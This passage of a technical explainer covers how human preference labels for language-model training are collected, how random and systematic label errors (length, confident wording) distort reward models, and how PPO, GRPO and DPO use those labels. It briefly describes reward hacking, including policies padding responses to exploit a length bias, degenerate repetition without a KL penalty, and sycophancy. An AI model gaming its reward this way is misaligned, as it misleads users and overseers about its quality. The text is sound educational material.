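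The starting point also changed, which may explain much of the drop in copying. The 2019 models that copied heavily went into reinforcement learning straight from pretraining, while every 2020 model started from a supervised model. When Ziegler and colleagues started from a supervised model in 2019, the resulting model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Labellers still preferred the model that copied heavily to this one on 80% of Reddit posts, so the 2019 labels did favour copying.

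Summaries that no trained model wrote provide a better test of the labelling. In 2019, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying of this kind did poorly with their labellers on Reddit posts, so their labellers seem to have applied a different standard. But the researchers had also removed very short reference summaries, which would have made the remaining ones harder to beat.

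On news articles, the 2020 labellers still preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary. The researchers suspected an error and checked 143 of these judgements. In 20 of them, the labeller had strongly preferred the first three sentences. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 omitted a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article, probably because news sites had written them as highlights for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that their labellers had been reasonable. Bad reference summaries may therefore explain some of what looked like bad labelling in 2019.

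The result of 61% against 43% is also limited by its baseline, a supervised model trained to imitate summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts. A fairer baseline would have imitated summaries written by trained labellers, using as much labeller time as the comparisons did, but the researchers could not afford to collect them. Differences in length also explained about a third of the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

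Collecting the comparisons under close supervision took thousands of hours of labellers' time and a lot of the researchers' own. Training the larger model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days.

### Screening and instructions

OpenAI used a test to help choose the labellers for InstructGPT, though the final choice was subjective. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often candidates agreed with researchers about which text was sensitive and which responses were better, with a rough cut-off of 75% for each. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text.

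Screening did not obviously make labellers agree more. Screened labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group from the same suppliers, hired without the test. This was not a controlled trial, and the screening was mainly meant to find people who would notice harmful content, but the result is a reason not to assume that screened labellers will be more consistent. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers only slightly less often, at 69.6%.

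A labeller who follows one set of instructions perfectly can produce labels that are wrong under another. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling InstructGPT's training data. For the final evaluation, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more, unless one response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes were low.

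Badly written instructions are common. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis which found that 77% of guidelines for human evaluation in language research had at least one recurring flaw, such as an ambiguous definition, an unclear rating scale or no guidance on edge cases. *Thomson* recommends screening instructions for these flaws before paying experts to follow them.

In 2022, according to Coyne, Anthropic mostly let its labellers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It chose them largely for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and banned only a few for very poor work. It did not filter them by agreement. Leaving out that filter makes sense if a developer wants to learn what people think these words mean, because an agreement test would remove people with unusual interpretations.

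### More labels or more questions

Having several people label each comparison is the simplest way to reduce slips. In the 2020 summarisation study, the majority choice of three labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. Using three labellers costs three times as much per comparison, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label so that they could cover more summaries. They found that each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so tripling it would add about 1.7. The two gains are measured differently, so we can't tell from them which is the better use of the money.

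Throwing labels away was usually a mistake, since even less reliable labels carried some information. The researchers tried removing labels given with low confidence, and then removing the labellers who agreed least with others, but neither improved the reward model.

Extra labels also reveal disagreements that more careful labelling would not remove. One Reddit post in the study came from a bride whose mother had left when she was 14 and who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary covered both the dress and her troubles with the bridal party, but said, slightly inaccurately, that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The second accurately reported her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, but left out the rest. Four labellers preferred the first summary and three preferred the second.

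Asking labellers about each quality separately shows the reasons for such a disagreement. In another exercise, labellers rated summaries from one to seven for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. Across models, coverage ratings closely tracked overall ratings, and coverage was also the quality that preference training had improved most. A developer who wanted accuracy to count for more would see from these ratings that labellers were giving coverage a lot of weight.

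InstructGPT's labellers also answered yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. OpenAI had earlier asked whether a response was "potentially harmful" but dropped the question because labellers had to guess how somebody might use the text. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe a problem with a summary instead of choosing the best summary. Labellers who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that each problem is real.

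Developers sometimes combine labels in ways that make agreement look higher than it was. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five labels for each pair, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three labels closest to each other and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. Suppose five people answer −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The rule keeps 1, 2 and 2, and the average rounds to 2, a clear win for the second response, even though two of the five people preferred the first. The dataset's kappa of 0.89 (weighted to penalise large disagreements more) measures agreement among the labels left after this filtering, so it is weak evidence of how often the original labellers agreed.

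### Experts and AI assistance

A labeller who doesn't understand a response can't reliably tell whether it is correct, however clear the instructions are. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA therefore required labellers to have relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for code and fluency for other languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. They had to justify each choice in a sentence or two and could search the internet but not use language models. Reward models trained on the 40,476 resulting samples scored about ten points higher than earlier ones on two benchmarks. The labellers' expertise may have contributed to this gain, but the dataset was also larger and more varied than its predecessor.

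Even among specialists, the supplier may affect the labels. Workers hired through Scale AI mostly gave firm preferences, while those hired through the translation company Translated tended to rate the responses as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its workers to make stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality.

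Two recent projects illustrate how much money and time such careful labelling takes. For *StoryAlign* (2026), graduates studying English judged stories, with a spot check after every 50 groups. This cost about $10,000, including the labelling software. *OSReward* (2026) needed verdicts on recordings of AI agents using computers. Three graduate students judged each recording independently and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours. At these prices, most developers cannot afford expert labels for millions of comparisons.

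Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had people label a small set carefully and AI judges label the rest. The human labellers had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI system run any code before judging it. They could consult language models but remained responsible for the verdict. This procedure for human labellers comes closer than most methods to checking correctness directly.

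The AI judges then labelled new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the judges' labels and tested it against the human ones. For each pair it got wrong, they fetched up to eight similar pairs for the judges to label next. If it was right but gave the chosen response only a 60% chance of winning, they fetched up to four, and if it gave a 90% chance, they fetched only one. The judges therefore mostly labelled the kinds of comparison on which the reward model performed poorly. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

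In the second stage, software filtered tens of millions of existing pairs with no further human labelling, using the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified labels. The researchers ended up with 26 million of 40 million pairs. A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on these pairs averaged 75.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues credit both the amount of data and how carefully it was selected, though their models also started from newer base models.

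The automatic filter is the weak point because it kept pairs without further checking when the reward model was confident in the existing label. If the reward model and the original labeller share a bias, such as a preference for confident or lengthy responses, the filter will keep the resulting bad labels.

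## Random and systematic errors in labels

A tired labeller may click the wrong response. These mistakes are random errors if they are as likely to favour one kind of response as another. A labeller who takes length as a sign of effort will keep choosing the longer response, which is a systematic error because the mistakes all favour the same feature. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors, but it also leads a reward model to learn the systematic ones more reliably.

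### Why random errors average out

Suppose that labellers who made no mistakes would prefer response A to response B with probability $P$, and that each label then has a probability $e$ of being reversed. A label in favour of A can come from a labeller who preferred A and recorded it correctly, or from one who preferred B and clicked the wrong button. The observed win rate for A is therefore

$$(1-e)P + e(1-P) = (1-2e)P + e$$

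Suppose A would win 80% of the labels without errors ($P = 0.8$), and each label has a 20% chance of being reversed ($e = 0.2$). A then wins 68% of the labels. A is still ahead, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so this pair needs about 2.8 times as many. For example, a majority vote needs 7 labels to have at least a 95% chance of picking A without reversals, and 19 with them.

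This only works if $e$ is below one half. At exactly one half, A wins 50% of the labels whatever $P$ is, and above one half the order reverses. There must also be enough comparisons. Since most datasets have only one label for each pair, the reward model has to average over many similar pairs instead, such as those with one clear explanation and one muddled one.

Random errors also shrink the differences between scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 80% corresponds to a score difference of 1.39, and a win rate of 68% to 0.75. The reward model would still rank A first but would underestimate how much better it is. The KL penalty then counts for more relative to the reward, so the policy moves less in the right direction.

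A majority vote among several labellers averages out some of the random error in the label for a single pair. If three labellers each have a 20% chance of error and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. That is the sum of a 9.6% chance that exactly two err and a 0.8% chance that all three do.

### Why more labels don't remove a bias

Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but B is longer and labellers treat the extra length as worth 0.8. Without this length bias, A would win 62% of comparisons. With it, B is 0.3 ahead and A wins only 43%. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will rank B above A, even though A is better.

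With a single label, A has a 43% chance of coming out ahead. The chance that A wins the majority falls to about 7% with 101 labels and about one in a million with 1,001. A panel of three doesn't help either if all three labellers share the bias, because A then wins the majority vote 39% of the time, slightly less often than with one labeller.

The bias reverses only comparisons where the real difference is smaller than 0.8, which is also where careful judgement matters most. If A were better by 2, it would still win 77% of the time. A policy trained against this reward model can gain 0.8 in reward by padding a response, which may be easier than improving it.

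Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, prove a general version of this result. They consider an agent that learns over $K$ rounds from $M$ sources of labels. Each source's choice probabilities can differ from an ideal labeller's by a total of at most $\omega$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent's total shortfall compared with the best policy is

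$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

Adding sources shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. An agent that treats biased labels as unbiased can do much worse, with a shortfall that grows as $\omega\sqrt{K}$.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

To measure the harm from wrong labels, researchers need to know which labels are right. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on real preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of responses from a much smaller language model, then corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels. They trained the small model on summarisation and dialogue with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on labelled pairs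 without a separate reward model.

At error rates below 30%, raising the error rate by ten points reduced the trained model's win rate over its starting point by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% error but made it slightly worse at 50%, when the labels contained no information. These results roughly match the formula, in which A's lead shrinks steadily as $e$ rises and the number of labels needed to detect that lead grows ever faster.

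Gao and colleagues also varied how the errors arose. Some simulated labellers reversed labels at random, some erred mostly on close comparisons, and some judged from scores with random noise added. At the same error rate, all three kinds did similar harm, and the researchers concluded that the rate of noise matters more than its type. But none of the labellers favoured a feature such as length, so the conclusion doesn't extend to systematic error.

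Two papers found that reward models can also learn from heavily corrupted labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from what an error-free labeller would have chosen. The relationship between the amount of data and the reward achieved kept the same shape, though the fit was looser, and the paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models scored 75.7% and 62.9% on two benchmarks when half of the labels were replaced with arbitrary ones, and close to chance when all of them were. The paper also reports that "systematic shift noise" did almost no harm, but this noise was a uniform shift in how labellers used the rating scale and didn't favour any kind of response.

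When labels are scarce, even a few random errors can do serious harm. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested learning algorithms on robot-control tasks, giving each a fixed number of comparisons between clips, judged by simulated labellers. The algorithms often performed poorly when the labeller made mistakes 10% of the time. They performed well when the labeller skipped comparisons in which neither clip showed the desired behaviour, or called similar clips equal. On a task with a four-legged robot, they sometimes learned better from these labellers than from one who always picked the correct winner. This suggests that letting people decline to choose is better than forcing them to guess.

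In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) reversed between 5% and 75% of the labels used to train a model with DPO. With labels from GPT-4 Turbo, the model scored 6.99 on MT-Bench when all the labels were intact and 6.98 when three-quarters were reversed. A likely explanation for the nearly equal scores is that the benchmark barely measured what the model learned from the labels. The model had scored 6.75 before any preference training, so there was little improvement to lose, and with human labels there was no improvement at all. Errors averaging out can't explain the result, because a model trained on mostly reversed labels should have learned the opposite preferences.

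### Length

Real labellers often favour particular features, such as length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three preference datasets, including WebGPT, in which people compared long responses to questions. Training with PPO on WebGPT increased the average response from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared responses of similar length from before and after training, they found that improvements at a given length accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward. The rest came from writing longer responses. On the other two datasets, improvements at a given length accounted for 27% and 53% of the gain.

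Always picking the longer response would match only 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, barely better than chance, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the model's predictions never became confident for most of the training pairs. Where they did, they mostly followed length, even on pairs where this gave the wrong answer. Length is easy for a network to detect, so a slight preference for longer responses in the labels became a strong one in the reward.

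They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the reward model. The judges may have been biased towards longer responses, but that can't fully explain the result. The longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these responses were longer on average than those of the policy trained for length.

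One remedy is to balance the data so that longer responses win as often as shorter ones. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, balancing led to shorter responses, which the judges preferred to those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that the model had learned little besides length. On the third dataset, the correlation with length stayed high even after balancing.

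*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences for style on LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots. Headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, even after controlling for length.

### Confident wording

A preference for confident responses can hide false statements, whereas a preference for long ones mainly wastes the reader's time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write in either a cautious, uncertain style or an authoritative, persuasive one. Labellers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

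| Style of response | Labellers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The labellers ranked the styles by number of errors in exactly the opposite order from the researchers. They found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. Cautious responses contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' labels aren't a perfect standard, since the researchers knew what they were testing, but the gap between the two groups' labels for assertive responses is very large.

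Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality, at 0.68. Good responses may sound more assertive, so this alone doesn't show that labellers rewarded confidence for its own sake. The experiment on factual errors is stronger evidence, because the researchers deliberately changed the style and could compare the labellers' verdicts with the researchers' own.

Movva and colleagues later found a related pattern in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question made a response 14 percentage points less likely to be preferred. Preferring a direct answer can be reasonable when one is available, but a reward model may learn to penalise uncertainty even where it is justified. Sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, can arise from the same kind of repeated error.

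### Can a better loss or filter correct the errors?

If the rate of random reversals is known, a developer can undo their average effect. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.2 from the observed 68% and dividing by 0.6 recovers the original 80%. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies the same idea to the training loss. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives, the corrected loss is

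$$\frac{(1-e)\,L_{\text{given}} - e\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}$$

where $L_{\text{given}}$ is the usual loss for the recorded label and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ is the loss if the label were the other way round. The method outperformed ordinary DPO in tests with noisy preferences. It also outperformed conservative DPO, a simpler method that trains the model to be less certain of every label.

The correction is only accurate if the assumed value of $e$ is. If a developer assumed an error rate of 0.3 in the same example, the correction would give 95% instead of 80%. Published estimates differ widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that most real labelling noise falls between 5% and 20%, while *PORT* (2026) cites studies that found errors in 20–40% of labels in common datasets. Gao and colleagues also used 20–40%, but they based it on how often labellers disagreed with a reference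 such as expert judgements, and some of that disagreement may come from differences in taste rather than errors.

Applying the same correction formula to every label can't fix a length bias. Random label reversals don't change the order of the responses, so the correction mainly restores the size of the differences between them. When a bias has reversed the order, the same correction strengthens the wrong preference.

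Newer methods try to identify individual bad labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. Training uses the label as it stands at a weight of 1, ignores it at 0.5 and reverses it at 0. The method trains a model with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weight of labels that the model strongly contradicts, and repeats. The trained model's win rate did not fall as the researchers increased the share of reversed labels from 10% to 30%.

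They also proved that even someone who knew the true scores couldn't reliably tell whether a single label had been reversed unless the two scores were far apart, because honest labellers often pick the lower-scoring response in close comparisons. If reversed and correct labels were equally common, the best possible test would misclassify 27% of labels at a score difference of 1, and just under 1% at a difference of 5.

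The proof that the method recovers the right preferences allows label reversals to depend on features of the responses, but it requires an initial model that already tends toward the right preferences. If labellers consistently reward length, the initial model will probably reward it too. It may then most strongly contradict the labels of careful labellers who chose a short, accurate response, and the method could reverse those labels.

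In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tested random errors by reversing some labels at random. In a separate experiment, they tested systematic errors by reversing labels according to length, so that shorter responses won more often. When they reversed 20% or more of the labels this way, Dr. DPO, an existing method for handling noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. Their own method did better than both, though it still got worse as the bias increased. It gives less weight to pairs whose preference weakens sharply when the model changes slightly. It also averages over the length of each response, which may have helped against the length bias.

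Filtering has similar limits. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs of responses that their original reward model scored clearly differently. This helped when errors were concentrated in close comparisons, even though a useful threshold removed more than half the data. It didn't help when labels were reversed at random, because those errors are as common in clear comparisons as in close ones. The filter also used the model that had defined the correct labels, which no real developer would have.

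Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the opposite. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap between an already trained model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, because a model can learn more from close comparisons. In more than two-thirds of cases, this worked better than training on the full dataset. The smallest gaps include negative ones, where the scoring model rates the rejected response above the chosen one, so the filter may keep some of the labels most likely to be wrong. Like the automatic filter in Skywork-Reward-V2, both methods rely on a model's scores and inherit its biases.

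### Finding out what a dataset rewards

To correct a systematic error, a developer first has to know what the labels favour. Singhal and colleagues tested a suspicion they had about length. Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds the features labels favour without anyone guessing them in advance.

The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one response's numbers from the other's in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data down into a few recurring patterns, on these differences. It learned 32 features for each dataset, with about four active in a typical pair. The researchers used a language model to describe each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on examples. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning. When used to predict labels,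 the features gave about 67% of the improvement over chance that a full reward model gave.

On LMArena, refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 points. Many of these refusals were appropriate, and the winning response often contained unsafe content. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the changed data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9% with the original labels. Guessing would have scored 25%. The model's performance on other tests did not fall significantly.

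The method can also reveal associations that a reward model might apply too widely. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. The researchers read the examples and concluded that labellers disliked these mentions because they were irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could instead learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

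*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) has the same purpose but compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles that people can inspect for bias. Movva and colleagues report that their own method found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI. However, their method finds correlations and doesn't prove that a feature caused the labellers' choices. It is also poorly suited to finding false statements. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numbers that represent a response's meaning are unlikely to capture whether it is true. An audit like this could show that labellers favour confident responses, but someone would still have to check whether those responses were accurate.

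### Bias or taste

Calling a preference for length an error assumes that length isn't part of what makes a response good. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer responses can be more informative, and some users want a full explanation. If training aims to give people whatever they choose, their choice of the longer response is correct by definition.

This objection is convincing for many features of style. Most labellers in Community Alignment preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs, and neither group was mistaken. Jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and less likely in HH-RLHF, probably because people wanted different things in the two settings. A developer who removed every such preference as bias would be imposing its own taste.

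It is much weaker for factual errors. Hosking and colleagues asked labellers whether a response was factually wrong and told them to look it up. A labeller who missed a false statement because it sounded confident had therefore made an error by the standard they were given. Researchers can test the effect of length by adding words that give no new information and seeing whether labellers still prefer the longer version.

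The refusals on LMArena are harder to classify. Reversing those 1,000 labels corrected mistakes by the researchers' standard, but by the voters' standard it made accurate records of their preferences inaccurate. A developer may have good reasons to overrule someone who wants help with something harmful, but doing so is a decision about values and not just data cleaning.

Labels that look like random errors may also reflect real disagreement. If each person gives only one label, the data look the same whether 20% of people firmly prefer response B or everyone prefers response A and 20% click B by mistake. A loss function that corrects for a 20% error rate would treat the minority's real preferences as mistakes.

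## What the optimiser does with the labels

The optimiser trains on the labels as given, including any mistakes. PPO, DPO and the newer GRPO use the labels differently, but in theory they can all arrive at the same policy, which depends only on the reference model, the rewards fitted to the labels and the strength of the KL penalty. This requires strong assumptions, and when they fail in practice, the methods produce different results.

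### The target policy

For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the policy's probability of producing response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. The aim of training is to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, and the number $\beta$ sets how much each unit of divergence costs. Without the second term, the best policy would give the highest-scoring response every time. With it, the best policy is

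$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, take logarithms and rearrange to get $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$\beta\ln Z \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

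The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The objective is therefore largest when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: vague, adequate and excellent. The reference model usually gives the vague one.

| | Vague | Adequate | Excellent |
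|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Target at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Target at β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Target at β = 0.5, with the last two rewards swapped | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

At $\beta = 1$, the numerators are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their total of 2.15 gives the third row. A policy that always gave the excellent response would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 2.30, for a net score of −0.30. The untrained model scores higher, at 0.50 with no penalty, and the target policy scores higher still, at 0.77.

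In the last row, labellers prefer the adequate response, perhaps because it sounds more confident. Its reward is now 2 and the excellent response's is 1. Only the labels have changed, but the target now gives the excellent response 4% of the time instead of 66%. A lower $\beta$ increases the effect of such an error, because each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

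The formula also assigns a target probability of zero to any response the reference model would never produce, however high its reward.

In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a program that scored how positive a text was, which let them check how close real training comes to this target. They estimated the target by sampling many continuations from the reference model and giving more weight to those with higher scores. After training on two million continuations, the policy's reward was still well below the target's, though longer training closed most of the gap. When they removed the KL penalty, the policy wrote strings of repeated words, such as "instantly easily easily easily".

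### The reversed reward

The 2019 accident mentioned earlier, in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward overnight, is an extreme case of the target following the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that a reversed reward would usually produce incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and with both reversed, the policy stayed close to natural language. It therefore wrote fluent, sexually explicit text even when the opening it had to continue was innocuous.

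With the reward reversed, the target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}$. In the example above, at $\beta = 0.5$, this target produces the vague response 93% of the time and the excellent one 0.3%. The algorithm optimised the reward it was given, and the labellers followed their instructions. Their consistency probably made the outcome worse, because a reward model that reliably recognises explicit text also reliably steers a reversed optimiser towards it. The researchers suggested letting any labeller halt a training run, just as any worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line.

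### PPO and GRPO

Nobody can calculate the target directly for a real language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. The GPT-2 model that wrote those summaries had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than $10^{350}$ possible sequences of 75 tokens. PPO instead moves towards the target by trial and error:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each response. The software then subtracts $\beta$ times the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. On average, this subtraction equals the KL penalty.
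3. The value network mentioned earlier, also called the critic, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Comparing these predictions with the actual reward gives each token an "advantage", an estimate of how much better or worse things went than expected.
4. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.
5. The policy, now slightly different, writes new responses, and the process repeats.

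A single batch is a small and noisy sample, so PPO uses "clipping" to limit the benefit of changing each token's probability. With a limit of 20%, if a token has a positive advantage and started with a probability of 0.10, raising its probability past 0.12 brings no further benefit. The next batch can move the probability again, so clipping limits the size of each step, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model.

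In the 2019 experiments, the policy wrote two million responses during a training run, but the reward model had learned from at most 60,000 comparisons. If the reward model has picked up a mistaken rule from those comparisons, the policy has many chances to exploit it. The researchers also found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random starting conditions sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments they therefore chose a distance and let the software adjust $\beta$ by up to 2% at a time to reach it.

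The critic takes a lot of compute and memory, because it has to be trained and stored alongside the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces it with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* sets out, the algorithm takes each response's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and every token in a response gets the same advantage. The rest is similar to PPO, including the clipping and the KL penalty. GRPO still needs a source of scores, which can be a reward model or a program that checks answers. Because of the division, scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 produce the same advantages as 0, 1 and 2. The KL penalty isn't rescaled in the same way, so it is in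 effect weaker on prompts where the responses score nearly the same, and small errors in the reward model can matter more there.

### How DPO avoids the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same target but used the formula in reverse. If a reward determines a best policy, then a policy also reveals the reward for which it would be best:

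$$r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$$

This still contains $Z$, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term $\beta\ln Z$ is the same for both, so it cancels. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the excellent response's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.343, and the logarithm of the ratio $0.343/0.10$ is 1.23. The adequate response's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.378, and the corresponding logarithm is 0.23. Subtracting the two logarithms gives 1, the difference between the rewards, without calculating $Z$.

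Putting this difference into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, as in the Bradley–Terry formula from earlier. The reference model generates two responses to each prompt, labellers choose between them, and the optimiser adjusts the policy to lower this loss over the whole dataset. The method uses no separate reward model or critic, and the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training. If the responses came from some other model, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model to imitate the chosen ones, so that it starts closer to the data.

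At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger for pairs where the policy's implied rewards disagree with the label. In experiments without this weighting, the model's writing could break down. Because of the weighting, a mislabelled pair has the most effect when the policy ranks the two responses correctly.

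To fit the labels, the policy has to change the probabilities of whole responses a lot, though the change per token can be small. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that predicts a 73% chance of winning must have shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of 22,000. If the change were all in the chosen response and that response were 200 tokens long, each token would need to become about 5% more likely.

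DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody labelled. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* gives an extreme example. The reference model gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third, and the only label marks the first response as better than the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, even if the policy nearly always gives the third. The original objective rules this out because the KL penalty for the third response would be infinite. Real networks don't assign a probability of exactly zero, but the example shows that DPO's loss doesn't contain the whole KL penalty.

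### When the methods share a target

Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO can express any reward a Bradley–Terry model can, apart from the harmless per-prompt constant described earlier. With unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, fitting a reward model and then maximising the objective would therefore give the same policy as DPO. PPO is one way to do that maximisation, and GRPO is another if we ignore its rescaling of the scores. But the equivalence relies on three conditions.

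The labels have to fit the Bradley–Terry model. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, they don't fit, and any method has to settle for a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Two teams could therefore reach different policies just by asking the same people about different pairs.

The labels also have to cover the responses that matter. A reward model can score a response unlike any that labellers compared, but that score is an extrapolation. DPO also changes the probability of such a response, but only indirectly, by changing the probabilities of the responses that labellers did compare.

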